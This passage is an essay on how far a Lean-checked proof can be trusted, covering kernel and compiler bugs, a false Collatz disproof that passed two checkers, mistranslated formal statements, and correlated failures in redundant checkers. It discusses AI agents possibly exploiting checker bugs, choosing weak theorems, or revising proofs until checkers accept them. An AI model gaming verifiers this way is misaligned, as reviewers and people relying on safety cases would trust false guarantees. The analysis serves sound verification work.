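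Anyone can add an axiom to a Lean file. If one of the robot's engineers declared as an axiom that the floor is always dry, the kernel would accept everything that follows from it. This axiom would appear in the list of axioms, which is short enough for a reviewer to read in full. But as Pollack points out, the reviewer has to trust the command that prints the list, because the proof is too long to search by hand.

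The lower layers of the trusted base, such as the compiler and processor, are harder to inspect but easier to vary. Pollack thought it unlikely that a fault in either would happen to make a checker accept a bad proof, and did not find it believable that independent platforms would make the same mistake. A bug in the checker's own code, however, is present on every machine that runs it, so the kernel is the part that most needs scrutiny.

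### Bugs in single checkers

*Lean4Lean* (2024), a paper on Mario Carneiro's project to verify a checker for Lean, notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel during the entire release history of Lean 3. Carneiro had also proved that version's logic consistent relative to set theory. But Lean 4 added features to the logic that the proof did not cover, and the old external checkers did not work with the new version.

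In 2026 people began using AI to search kernels for bugs and quickly found some. A researcher working with Claude found seven in Rocq's kernel. Patrick Hulin, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found one in Lean's that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any statement, including a contradiction. Lean's developers fixed it in version 4.32.1 on 22 July. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) plays down the danger because the malicious program has to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already has cruder ways to fake a result. The bug did not affect people who used comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

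According to the notes for a later release of Lean, some other bugs survive when a proof is exported, so they can mislead comparator too unless it also runs an external checker. Later in July, for example, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed two checkers. An ordinary user would be unlikely to run into most of these bugs by accident. The ones in de Moura's postmortem can be reached only through metaprogramming, in which a program sends material directly to the kernel and bypasses the part of Lean that normally prepares it. De Moura rejects the suggestion that Lean should restrict metaprogramming, because an attacker could also write the files or alter the memory directly. He thinks the kernel has to reject bad input on its own.

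*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a different kind of fault, in Lean's compiler. Lean has a function that cuts a piece out of a string of text. When the starting position is astronomically large, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole text. This bug affected proofs because Lean's native_decide command runs a compiled program and accepts its answer as an axiom. It was therefore possible to prove both that the piece of text was empty and that it was not. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, and Trail of Bits used this one to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

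The kernel worked correctly throughout, but with an extra axiom, which appeared in the list of axioms. Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof with Lean 4.33.1, one of the affected versions, but the list for that proof contains no such axiom, so the fault can't have affected it. An engineer who used native_decide to speed up the braking proof would add Lean's whole compiler to the trusted base, and should state this in the safety case.

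How much a rare kernel bug matters depends on who or what is looking for proofs. Suppose an AI system submits a million wrong proofs of the braking claim, and each has a one in a billion chance of getting past the kernel. The chance that at least one gets through is about 1 in 1,000. If the claim is false, there is no correct proof to find, so the search can succeed only through a bug. A system that adjusts its attempts according to the kernel's verdicts might find a bug sooner than this estimate implies.

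### A kernel with a proof of its own

In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, describes how these bugs led him to write a new kernel. The usual defence had been to run several checkers in the hope that they would not share a bug, but he thought the real solution was a verified checker, one that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement.

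At the end of July, he tried a less ambitious approach with Claude, a checker that justified each of its steps in a simpler logical system based on set theory. It would have produced evidence for one proof at a time, without showing anything about the checker in general. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, and he abandoned it. The attempt did produce a useful tool that builds Lean's inductive types out of a few basic ones, much as Paulson recommends.

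Claude wrote both the verified checker that followed, con-leche, and its proof, under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Breitner. The proof relies on Carneiro's model, in which every Lean expression stands for a set. A true statement stands for a set with a member, a false statement for the empty set, and a proof of a statement for a member of that statement's set. Claude proved that any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model of this kind. If con-leche accepted a proof of a false statement, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible.

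This rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking algorithm, the kind of mistake behind the Collatz bug. It also covers Lean's logic, which some people had doubted. It does not make con-leche slower. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

The proof does not cover the compiler and runtime that con-leche relies on, so a fault in Lean's compiler could still make con-leche accept a bad proof. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. De Moura considers it very unlikely that Rust's compiler or runtime has the same fault as Lean's compiler. For someone who uses both programs, the remaining risk lies mostly in the algorithm, its proof and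 the set theory behind it, which the two programs share. The proof that they follow the same algorithm also depends on Aeneas.

Neither program shows that the official kernel is correct. Carneiro's checker, lean4lean, may come closer because it follows the official code so closely that it had the Collatz bug too. De Moura expects the verification of lean4lean to be complete within months, and says that trying to verify the faulty part would have exposed the bug.

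The Riemann proof was the first big test of con-leche. Sutherland recorded that on the day the proof was released, the copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean declined to check it because it used a kind of inductive type they did not support. A newer version of con-leche did support it, and accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported the next day that con-ron had accepted the proof too. All the checkers worked on an exported file that could not run any code, so a malicious program in the source could not have interfered. In a safety case, the record should name the exact version of the checker, just as the claim names the version of the robot, because one version of con-leche accepted the proof that day and another did not.

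As AI systems wrote more and larger Lean proofs, some people started to wonder whether these systems might exploit kernel bugs instead of finding real proofs. Breitner calls this worry theoretical. By early December he had seen publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky, but he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. Few people are better placed to notice, but this is one person's experience over a few months, and he might have missed a successful exploit.

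### Who checks the checker's proof

The official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent, so a bug in that kernel could have hidden a mistake in the proof. Running con-leche on its own proof would not rule out such a mistake, because an unsound checker might accept a false proof of its own soundness. Pollack saw this problem in 1997, when he considered verifying the whole stack of software and hardware under a checker. The verification would be another formal proof too long to read, so people would need a checker they already trusted before they could believe it.

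Verifying con-leche still makes the problem smaller, because the official Lean kernel then has to be right about one fixed consistency proof instead of every new proof. People can study that proof for years and check it again with other programs. A false theorem can get through only if the official kernel accepted a flawed consistency proof, the flaw conceals a real mistake in con-leche, and the false theorem's proof exploits that mistake. Because Claude wrote the consistency proof, the danger from persistent search applies to it too, but only once.

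Some assumptions remain however many checkers people verify. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system capable of basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so a proof that Lean's logic is consistent has to assume something that Lean can't prove. For con-leche, that assumption is the consistency of the set theory in the model. The hardware also has to behave as its designers expect, which people know from physics and testing. Pollack had hoped to make believing a formal proof no different in principle from believing one in a journal, but he concluded that this dependence on the physical world prevented it.

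## Whether the checked statement matches the safety claim

Suppose every part of the trusted base works and the kernel has accepted the robot's braking proof. The maker then knows that a formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, but the hospital wants to know whether the robot will stop before it hits someone. The proof helps with that only if the formal statement is faithful, meaning that it is an accurate translation of the informal English claim into Lean.

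No kernel can check whether the formal statement matches the safety claim, because a kernel receives only the formal statement and its proof, not the English sentence in the safety case or what the engineers meant by it. In 1997, Pollack left this judgement to people. It has become harder since, because AI systems now write many of the formal statements as well as the proofs, and the statements sometimes depend on thousands of lines of definitions.

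### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives this Lean version in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts the line as a well-formed statement.

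This mistake would probably be found, since nobody can prove a false statement and someone would eventually ask why. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If the line had covered only positive numbers and fixed n at 4, a case that Fermat proved, the kernel would accept a fairly short proof, and the result could still be named Fermat's Last Theorem in the file.

Misleading definitions have the same effect. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven tiny Lean files. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one treats 1 as a prime number. The three files that rely on tricks with definitions or types passed every automated check, including one by a separate kernel, and a reader can catch them only by looking at the statement and its definitions.

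### Four questions about "checked in Lean"

Buzzard proposes four questions to ask when someone says that Lean has checked a theorem, especially if an AI system wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the official kernel?

Software can do most of the checking for the last three. Compiling may take a large computer. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he declined to vouch for the proof until the company gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A reviewer can search for placeholders and extra axioms to see whether the code proves its theorem. De Moura describes a single command that guards against kernel bugs by rechecking a proof with the four additional kernels that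 now come with Lean. No such command exists for checking whether the formal statement matches the informal one.

OpenAI's October release shows why someone has to compare the checked statement with the claim. About 290 of its articles came with Lean code, and in around 38 of them the code doesn't state the main theorem. One article claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only the article's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI described the files only as code that goes with the articles, but a reader who assumed that Lean had checked each article's main result would be wrong about one time in eight.

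Reading a statement can itself take a lot of work. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is in a file that imports over 250,000 lines, and a reader would have to check the roughly 5,600 that contain the definitions. These definitions cover all the sporadic groups, which belong to no general family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that its AI agents proved it.

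That is good evidence against some mistakes. If a definition had left out a group that belongs on the list, the statement would be false and would have no proof. But if a definition let in groups that don't belong, the theorem would only become easier to prove. Similarly, a successful proof of a safety claim suggests that the statement isn't too strong, but the hospital should worry that it is too weak.

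Definitions can also take longer to formalise than proofs. Buzzard (2025) recalls a challenge that the mathematician Peter Scholze set for Lean users. The original text reduced the result to a concrete statement about undergraduate-level objects in fewer than ten lines, then proved that statement in about eight pages. Volunteers formalised the eight-page proof in six months but needed more than a year for the reduction. Buzzard has always resisted trusting AI with definitions.

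Mathematicians with simpler needs have found this check easier. Taylor (2026) reports in *Lean for the working mathematician* that about ten hours of classes taught him enough to check later that AI had formalised his papers correctly. But he knew exactly what his own theorems meant, and he could build on Mathlib, whose definitions experts have already examined. A regulator's reviewer who reads a statement about someone else's robot lacks that knowledge of what it should mean, and can rely on Mathlib only for the mathematical terms.

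### Proofs that change in translation

A formal proof may not match the readable text that accompanies it, even when its main statement is faithful. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT an argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The argument wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0. ChatGPT returned a correct proof based on the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

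They found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the article uses the first m + 4 derivatives of one function to bound the first m derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code is weaker because it needs m + 5 derivatives, and its proof relies on a different infinite series. A bound on the effect of pressure also differs in both its form and its proof. Bastounis and his co-authors accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem and do not claim that the article is wrong, but they argue that the article still needs ordinary peer review.

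Someone who needs only the main theorem can ignore these differences. They matter more to an engineer who takes an intermediate result from the readable version of the braking proof, perhaps to work out how a heavier battery affects the stopping distance, because Lean may never have checked that result.

AI systems have also done badly at judging whether translations are faithful. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. The project checked the translations mostly with other AI models. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who examined one book in which Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements and could not find one without a fatal error.

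### What the impossibility result rules out

The same paper contains a proof that no AI system can always translate mathematics faithfully. The example is a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution, then makes a trivial algebraic remark about 1/(n + 1). If the equation is x + y = n, then x = n and y = 0 is always a solution, so no such n exists. A translation can still pass Lean's check, because Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The code then sets n to 0 without warning and proves the remark.

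To avoid this mistake every time, a translator would have to know, for every equation of this kind, whether a suitable n exists. If the equations have at least nine unknowns besides n, no program can always decide this, even with an imaginary device that solves the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Adding more layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition makes the problem harder without limit. Bastounis and his co-authors therefore call faithful translation "harder than any computational problem", meaning any problem at a finite level in a standard ranking of difficulty.

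This rules out a translator that always gives either a faithful translation or a correct verdict that none exists, but not one that sometimes answers "unknown". The limit also applies to a team of mathematicians following a fixed procedure. A translator could also add "if such an n exists" to the theorem, which departs slightly from the textbook but makes the doubt visible to a reviewer.

The theorem does not show how often translations go wrong in practice. It also has little bearing on the robot, because nobody doubts that a speed or a distance exists. The actual mistranslations in the paper are better evidence for a safety case, but they are a handful of examples that critics went looking for, so they cannot be used to estimate a rate.

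### What the Yang–Mills committee checked

In October 2026 OpenAI announced a machine-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. Five physicists and mathematicians formed a committee to examine it. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements agreed with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one.

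Douglas and colleagues considered checking the formal proof a job for a computer, and thought the hard question was whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. They had an answer by 25 November. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as a test was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. A theorem like this can be too weak if its conditions also fit a simpler theory, such as one whose particles never interact. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

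The kernel could not detect the weakness, and finding it required specialists. The committee's chair, David Gross, shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force. Few safety cases will get reviewers like that, but they can adopt one of the committee's ideas, which is to publish a proof with an account of what it does and does not establish.

### From the model to the machine

A theorem about a braking system describes a mathematical model of the brakes, so unlike a theorem about prime numbers, it can be stated faithfully and still be wrong about the real system. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* shows how easily writers confuse the model with the real thing. The AI models that write this website used Buzzard's questions to audit the 26 Lean files behind its pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files prove. The audit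 also listed twenty lesser discrepancies, mostly cases where the file proved something exact about a definition but the page described the real thing that the definition stood for.

The philosopher James Fetzer's famous attack on formal verification, *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), is based on this distinction.

1. A proof about a program shows what follows from assumptions about an abstract machine.
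2. A running program is a process in a physical machine.
3. People can learn only from experience whether the physical machine behaves like the abstract one.
4. So no proof can guarantee, by itself, what a running program will do.

Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal to condemn the article and the decision to publish it. A common reply was that nobody who verified programs had ever claimed otherwise. Fetzer's conclusion is hard to dispute, but proofs are still very useful because they can rule out mistakes in a program's logic, so that engineers can concentrate their tests on the hardware and the assumptions.

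In the 1980s a British defence laboratory, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for safety-critical equipment. The chip's promoters advertised a proof that it conformed to its formal specification. The designers had described VIPER at several levels of detail, from the effect of each instruction down to the circuit. Avra Cohn at Cambridge used the proof assistant HOL to connect the upper levels, but the formal proof did not reach the circuit. Cohn warned in 1989 that verification compares one model of a device with another, and that nobody can prove anything about a physical chip or what its designers intended. Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt reviewed VIPER for NASA and found that its designers had simulated and checked it extensively but had not formally verified it.

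Charter Technologies, which had licensed the technology, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991 over the claims made for the VIPER chip. The company went into liquidation before the case came to trial, so no court ruled on what a buyer may expect from the word "proof". VIPER's promoters had overlooked two gaps. The proof did not cover the circuit design, which more work by Cohn could have fixed, and it did not cover the physical chip, which no further proof work could have fixed.

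Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues at the University of Washington measured where such gaps cause trouble. In 2017 they examined three distributed systems, which are programs that run on many computers at once, whose developers had verified them formally. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, files and operating system | 11 |
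| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. Fonseca's team found no mistakes in the protocols that the developers had proved correct, although such mistakes are common in systems without proofs. The study is small, but it supports both Fetzer and his critics. The proofs worked where they applied, and most of the failures came from false assumptions about the surrounding software. The team could also predict where to look for bugs, and its testing tool detected 13 of the 16 automatically.

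### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan for applying formal proof to AI makes the model an explicit part of the guarantee. David Dalrymple and colleagues, among them Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain;
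- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, provided that the world model is right.

The certificate may put a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. What this means for the real world follows from elementary probability:

P(harm) ≤ P(model wrong) + P(harm | model right).

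Suppose a verifier shows that, if the model is right, the robot has at most a 1 in a million chance of hitting someone on a delivery. If the floor is more slippery than the model allows on 1 delivery in 100, the guarantee is only that the chance of hitting someone is at most about 1 in 100. A stronger proof can't lower that bound, but a better model or drier floors could.

Andrew Dickson's basic objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is Fetzer's point that proofs are about symbols and not about the world. Dickson adds that the harms people fear most from AI, such as an engineered disease, depend on biology and human behaviour that nobody can model in enough detail. Even with a good model, he argues, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. He doubts that AI will remove these obstacles soon. He also points out that the buyer of a physical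 device has to inspect the machine itself, and keep inspecting it, to know that a proof about it still applies.

Supporters of the plan reply that the guarantee is explicitly relative to a model, and that they never promised certainty about the world. The model doesn't have to predict everything. Engineers often use cautious models that overestimate danger, for example by assuming the weakest steel a supplier might deliver. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens, and switch to a simpler and safer controller when the two diverge.

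These replies are convincing for systems whose dangers people can describe with physical or digital limits, such as a robot's speed or a program's access to files. They are much less convincing for a general-purpose chatbot, where Dickson's argument is stronger for now. A cautious model of every way a conversation might lead someone to do harm would probably rule out most conversations, and nobody knows how to write a less cautious model that is still reliable.

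Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to a programme under Dalrymple to develop these ideas. AI has also made the proving much faster. In a June presentation, Lean (2026) reports that Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore, with Claude's help, verified the borrow checker of Move, a programming language for smart contracts, in 27 working days. A borrow checker enforces rules about which parts of a program may use a piece of data. Without AI, the same job was estimated to take five to six months. Claude handled routine cases and repaired proofs, but new proof strategies still required human insight.

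VeriBench, a benchmark presented in *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025), goes further by requiring a model to turn Python programs into Lean code, tests, correctness theorems and proofs. A model that writes its own theorems can make its task easier by choosing weak ones, so reading the statements carefully matters more as proofs become easier to produce. Both projects concern software, for which an exact specification is at least possible, so they do little to help someone who has to describe a physical setting, such as a hospital corridor, mathematically.

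### The robot on a wet floor

The braking proof assumes a dry floor. Suppose that the robot's top speed v is 1.5 metres per second, that its brakes respond within t = 0.2 seconds, and that it starts to brake when an obstacle is 0.6 metres away. Its stopping distance is

d = vt + v² / (2μg),

where g is 9.8 metres per second squared and μ measures the grip between the wheels and the floor. On a dry floor with μ = 0.6, the robot needs about 0.49 metres and stops in time. On a wet floor with μ = 0.2, it needs about 0.87 metres and hits the obstacle at roughly 1 metre per second. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies.

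How easily a reviewer can spot the assumption depends on where the engineers put it. If they declared it as an axiom, it appears in Lean's list of axioms. If they made it a condition of the theorem, it appears in the theorem's statement but not in that list. If they wrote 0.6 into the definition of stopping distance, it appears in neither, so a reviewer must read the definition to find it. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, trains students to distinguish a full result from one that holds only under a condition.

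A condition in the theorem is the best choice for a safety case, because it can become a separate claim with its own evidence. The maker could measure the grip of the floors on the robot's routes, or require cleaners to keep the robot out until the floor is dry. The maker could also make the robot brake at 0.9 metres, and prove the theorem for any floor with a friction coefficient μ of at least 0.2.

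The engineers can't read the proof, but the statement and its definitions may take up only a page or two, so people can check that part in full. There are several ways to test it:

- Ask someone who did not write the statement to read it, with every definition it depends on, and explain in plain English what it rules out.
- Prove consequences that ought to follow. Less grip should never shorten the stopping distance, but an attempt to prove this for every μ from 0 upwards would fail. Lean defines division by zero as 0, so with no grip at all the formula gives a braking distance of zero.
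- Try to prove the statement false. A search through small numbers would find the zeros in Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem almost at once.
- Show that all the conditions can hold together. If one condition requires the brakes to respond within 0.2 seconds and another sets the response time at 0.25, no robot meets both, and Lean will accept a proof of anything about such a robot.
- Break the model on purpose. If the proof still goes through after someone deletes the brake command, the statement isn't about the brakes.
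- Have a second person formalise the same English sentence, then prove that the two versions are equivalent. If they aren't, the sentence was ambiguous or somebody made a mistake.

Having an AI model translate the formal statement back into English can also help a reader, but as Bastounis and his co-authors note, someone then has to check that the new translation is faithful too.

These tests can improve the statement, but they don't show anything about the floor. To test the model, the maker has to drive the robot at full speed along a freshly mopped corridor towards a padded dummy, and compare the robot's stopping distance with the 0.87 metres that the formula predicts.

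## How much a second, independent check adds

A regulator who isn't satisfied with one check of the robot's braking proof can ask for a second. How much the second check adds depends on how likely the two are to fail together. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when two supposedly independent checks fail for the same reason or on the same hard input.

### Three ways to check again

The regulator could run the same checker on the same proof on another computer. This guards against damaged files and hardware faults, but not against a mistake in the checker's code, which would give the same wrong answer every time.

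A separately written checker gives more protection. Chris Bailey's nanoda checks Lean proofs with its own code, written in Rust, so some faults in Lean's software can't affect it. One such fault, in the memory management beneath the official kernel, could have led to a proof of a contradiction on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory (Lean, 2026, notes for version 4.33.1). But a separate program can still share a lot with the original. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, from a website that compares Lean checkers, calls lean4lean "not really an independent implementation" because its code derives directly from the official kernel.

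Checks that use different methods share even fewer sources of error. On 20 July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. Others verified the counterexample in Lean, while Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it in Isabelle, which has a different logic and kernel. A bug in Lean's kernel could not have affected both verifications. For the robot, driving it at a padded dummy is a different method from proving a theorem about its brakes.

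### Why separately written programs fail together

Suppose two teams write the same program without talking to each other, and each version fails on 1% of inputs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows why both versions will usually fail together on more than 0.01% of inputs, the figure obtained by multiplying the two failure rates.

Let q(x) be the chance that a version by a randomly chosen team fails on input x, and let p be the average of q over all the inputs that the program will meet. Because the teams work separately, the chance that both versions fail on a particular input x is q(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

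P(both fail) = E[q²] = p² + Var(q),

where Var(q) is the variance of q, a measure of how much the difficulty varies from input to input. A variance is never negative, so the chance of a joint failure is at least p². It equals p² only if all inputs are equally hard, apart from any that never come up. The teams don't need to copy each other or share a teacher for their failures to coincide. It is enough that some inputs are harder than others.

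The effect can be large. Suppose that 1% of inputs are so hard that half of all versions fail on them, and that versions fail on the rest only 0.505% of the time. Then

- p = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.00505 ≈ 1%;
- E[q²] = 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.00505² ≈ 0.25%.

The two versions fail together about 25 times as often as the 0.01% rate expected if their failures were independent, and nearly all of these joint failures happen on the hard inputs.

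A majority vote among three versions would help even less. On a hard input, each version has a 50% chance of failing, and so does the majority. The overall failure rate drops from 1% to about 0.51%, compared with 0.03% if the versions failed independently. If some inputs cause more than half of all versions to fail, adding versions to the vote makes the majority more likely to fail on those inputs.

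Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the model to versions developed by different methods. If the second method has failure chance r(x), the covariance of q and r replaces the variance of q. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two methods can fail together less often than independence predicts if the inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

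*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Engineers were already relying on something like independent failure. Airbus, for example, used two separately written programs to control the A310's slats and flaps.

Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a Pascal program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out faults the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and compared their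 outputs with those of a reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

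About half of the faults involved two or more programs. In one case, students had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. Some of them checked the angle at one of the points, but handled only one of the two angles a straight line can give, 0 and 180 degrees. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second program failed, so did the first. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then all involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain them.

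Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of this kind of programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They said the experiment used a "casual programming process" and far too few tests (200), and they expected a more rigorous process to remove most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the student programmers had tested their programs before the 200 tests, and that the programs were more reliable than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. They also found no evidence that the critics had tested for independence. A NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which used a method close to the one the critics recommended, tested for independence and also rejected it.

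The reply is convincing about independence, but redundancy can still be useful, and Knight and Leveson never claimed otherwise. In their data, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for a vote among three, a roughly 17-fold reduction. Their counts imply that the vote's rate would have been about 0.000001 if the programs had failed independently. The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines) and all solved the same problem.

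*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. It combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting attempts passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with a predicted 115. Many of the faulty programs computed the circle that passes through three points, although the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

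Programs written in different languages still failed on the same inputs. Of the 146 different-language pairs in which both programs had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while no group of three failed more than 419 times. Voting was therefore very good at removing mistakes unique to one program but poor at removing shared ones.

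It is also hard to show that any particular pair of programs fails independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. A safety case that multiplies two small failure rates therefore needs some other reason to believe that the failures are independent.

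### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that a simple procedure, applied repeatedly to any positive whole number, eventually reaches 1. The procedure halves the number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Nobody has found a number for which this fails to reach 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof that he had produced with AI assistance. It had no placeholders for missing steps, and both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of a contradiction and reported a bug in the kernel. De Moura says Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

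The disproof had got through because of two unrelated bugs:

- The official kernel failed to check part of certain nested definitions. It replaced them with a simpler helper definition, and any parameter that the helper didn't mention dropped out before the kernel had checked it properly.
- Nanoda did check that parameter, but it made a mistake with projections, which are expressions that take one field out of a record. It did not verify that the expression named the right type of record.

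The disproof contained a malformed projection in exactly the parameter that the official kernel ignored. Nanoda examined the projection and accepted it.

Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the fix came a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested another explanation, that AI models had recently become strong enough to find bugs like these. The false proof is now a standard test for Lean checkers. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* shows that the current official kernel and nanoda both reject it, while version 4.28.0 of the official kernel accepts it.

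### A proof that someone has selected to pass

Multiplying failure rates would have been badly misleading here, even if the two checkers had been independent. If each checker accepted one false proof in a billion and their mistakes were unrelated, a false proof picked at random would get past both about once in 10^18 attempts. But Kumar's proof was not picked at random. It contained the one kind of expression that nanoda handled wrongly, in the one place that the official kernel didn't check.

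Eckhardt and Lee's formula has the same limitation, because it averages over the inputs that a program meets in ordinary use. Someone searching for a false proof that passes can choose the input. It then matters whether any false proof gets past both checkers and how hard it is to find, however rare such proofs are. According to the notes for the version of Lean that fixed the Collatz bug (Lean, 2026), a single proof can exploit this bug together with an unrelated one in an external checker. Such a proof could get past both checkers, although neither bug alone would be enough.

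A proof can be selected to pass both checkers without anyone acting maliciously. This happens if the robot's maker has an AI agent revise the braking proof until both checkers accept it. The maker can reduce the danger by keeping one checker out of the search and running it only on the finished proof, which then hasn't been selected to pass that checker. This advantage disappears if the agent receives the verdict and tries again.

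### What nanoda caught and what it missed

In response to the Collatz episode, Paulson objected that he knew of no kernel error that an independent checker had caught. He also argued that storing proofs is part of the problem, because the systems that store them are the ones that put so much into their kernels.

By contrast, the independent checker nanoda caught all the kernel mistakes that OpenAI's security-focused AI system found soon afterwards. De Moura lists six fixes for them. A later bug in how the kernel stored comparison results let an OpenAI agent produce two different false proofs, and nanoda caught both.

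The two checkers were later found to share a bug. Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal, so nobody should be able to extract data from a proof, because two "equal" proofs could then give different data, which is a contradiction. The kernel therefore checks whether it is dealing with a proposition before it allows an extraction. In some cases it couldn't determine this, and it assumed the answer was no when it should have reported an error. Both the kernel and nanoda accepted a false proof that exploited this. Lean's developers fixed their kernel in version 4.33.1, on 21 August. They believe that lean4lean never had the bug, even though its code is much closer to the official kernel's than nanoda's is.

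| Fault in the official kernel or the software beneath it | Result with nanoda |
|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter (Collatz) | Did not have this bug, but an older version accepted the proof because of another |
| Mistakes behind six fixes | Caught all of them |
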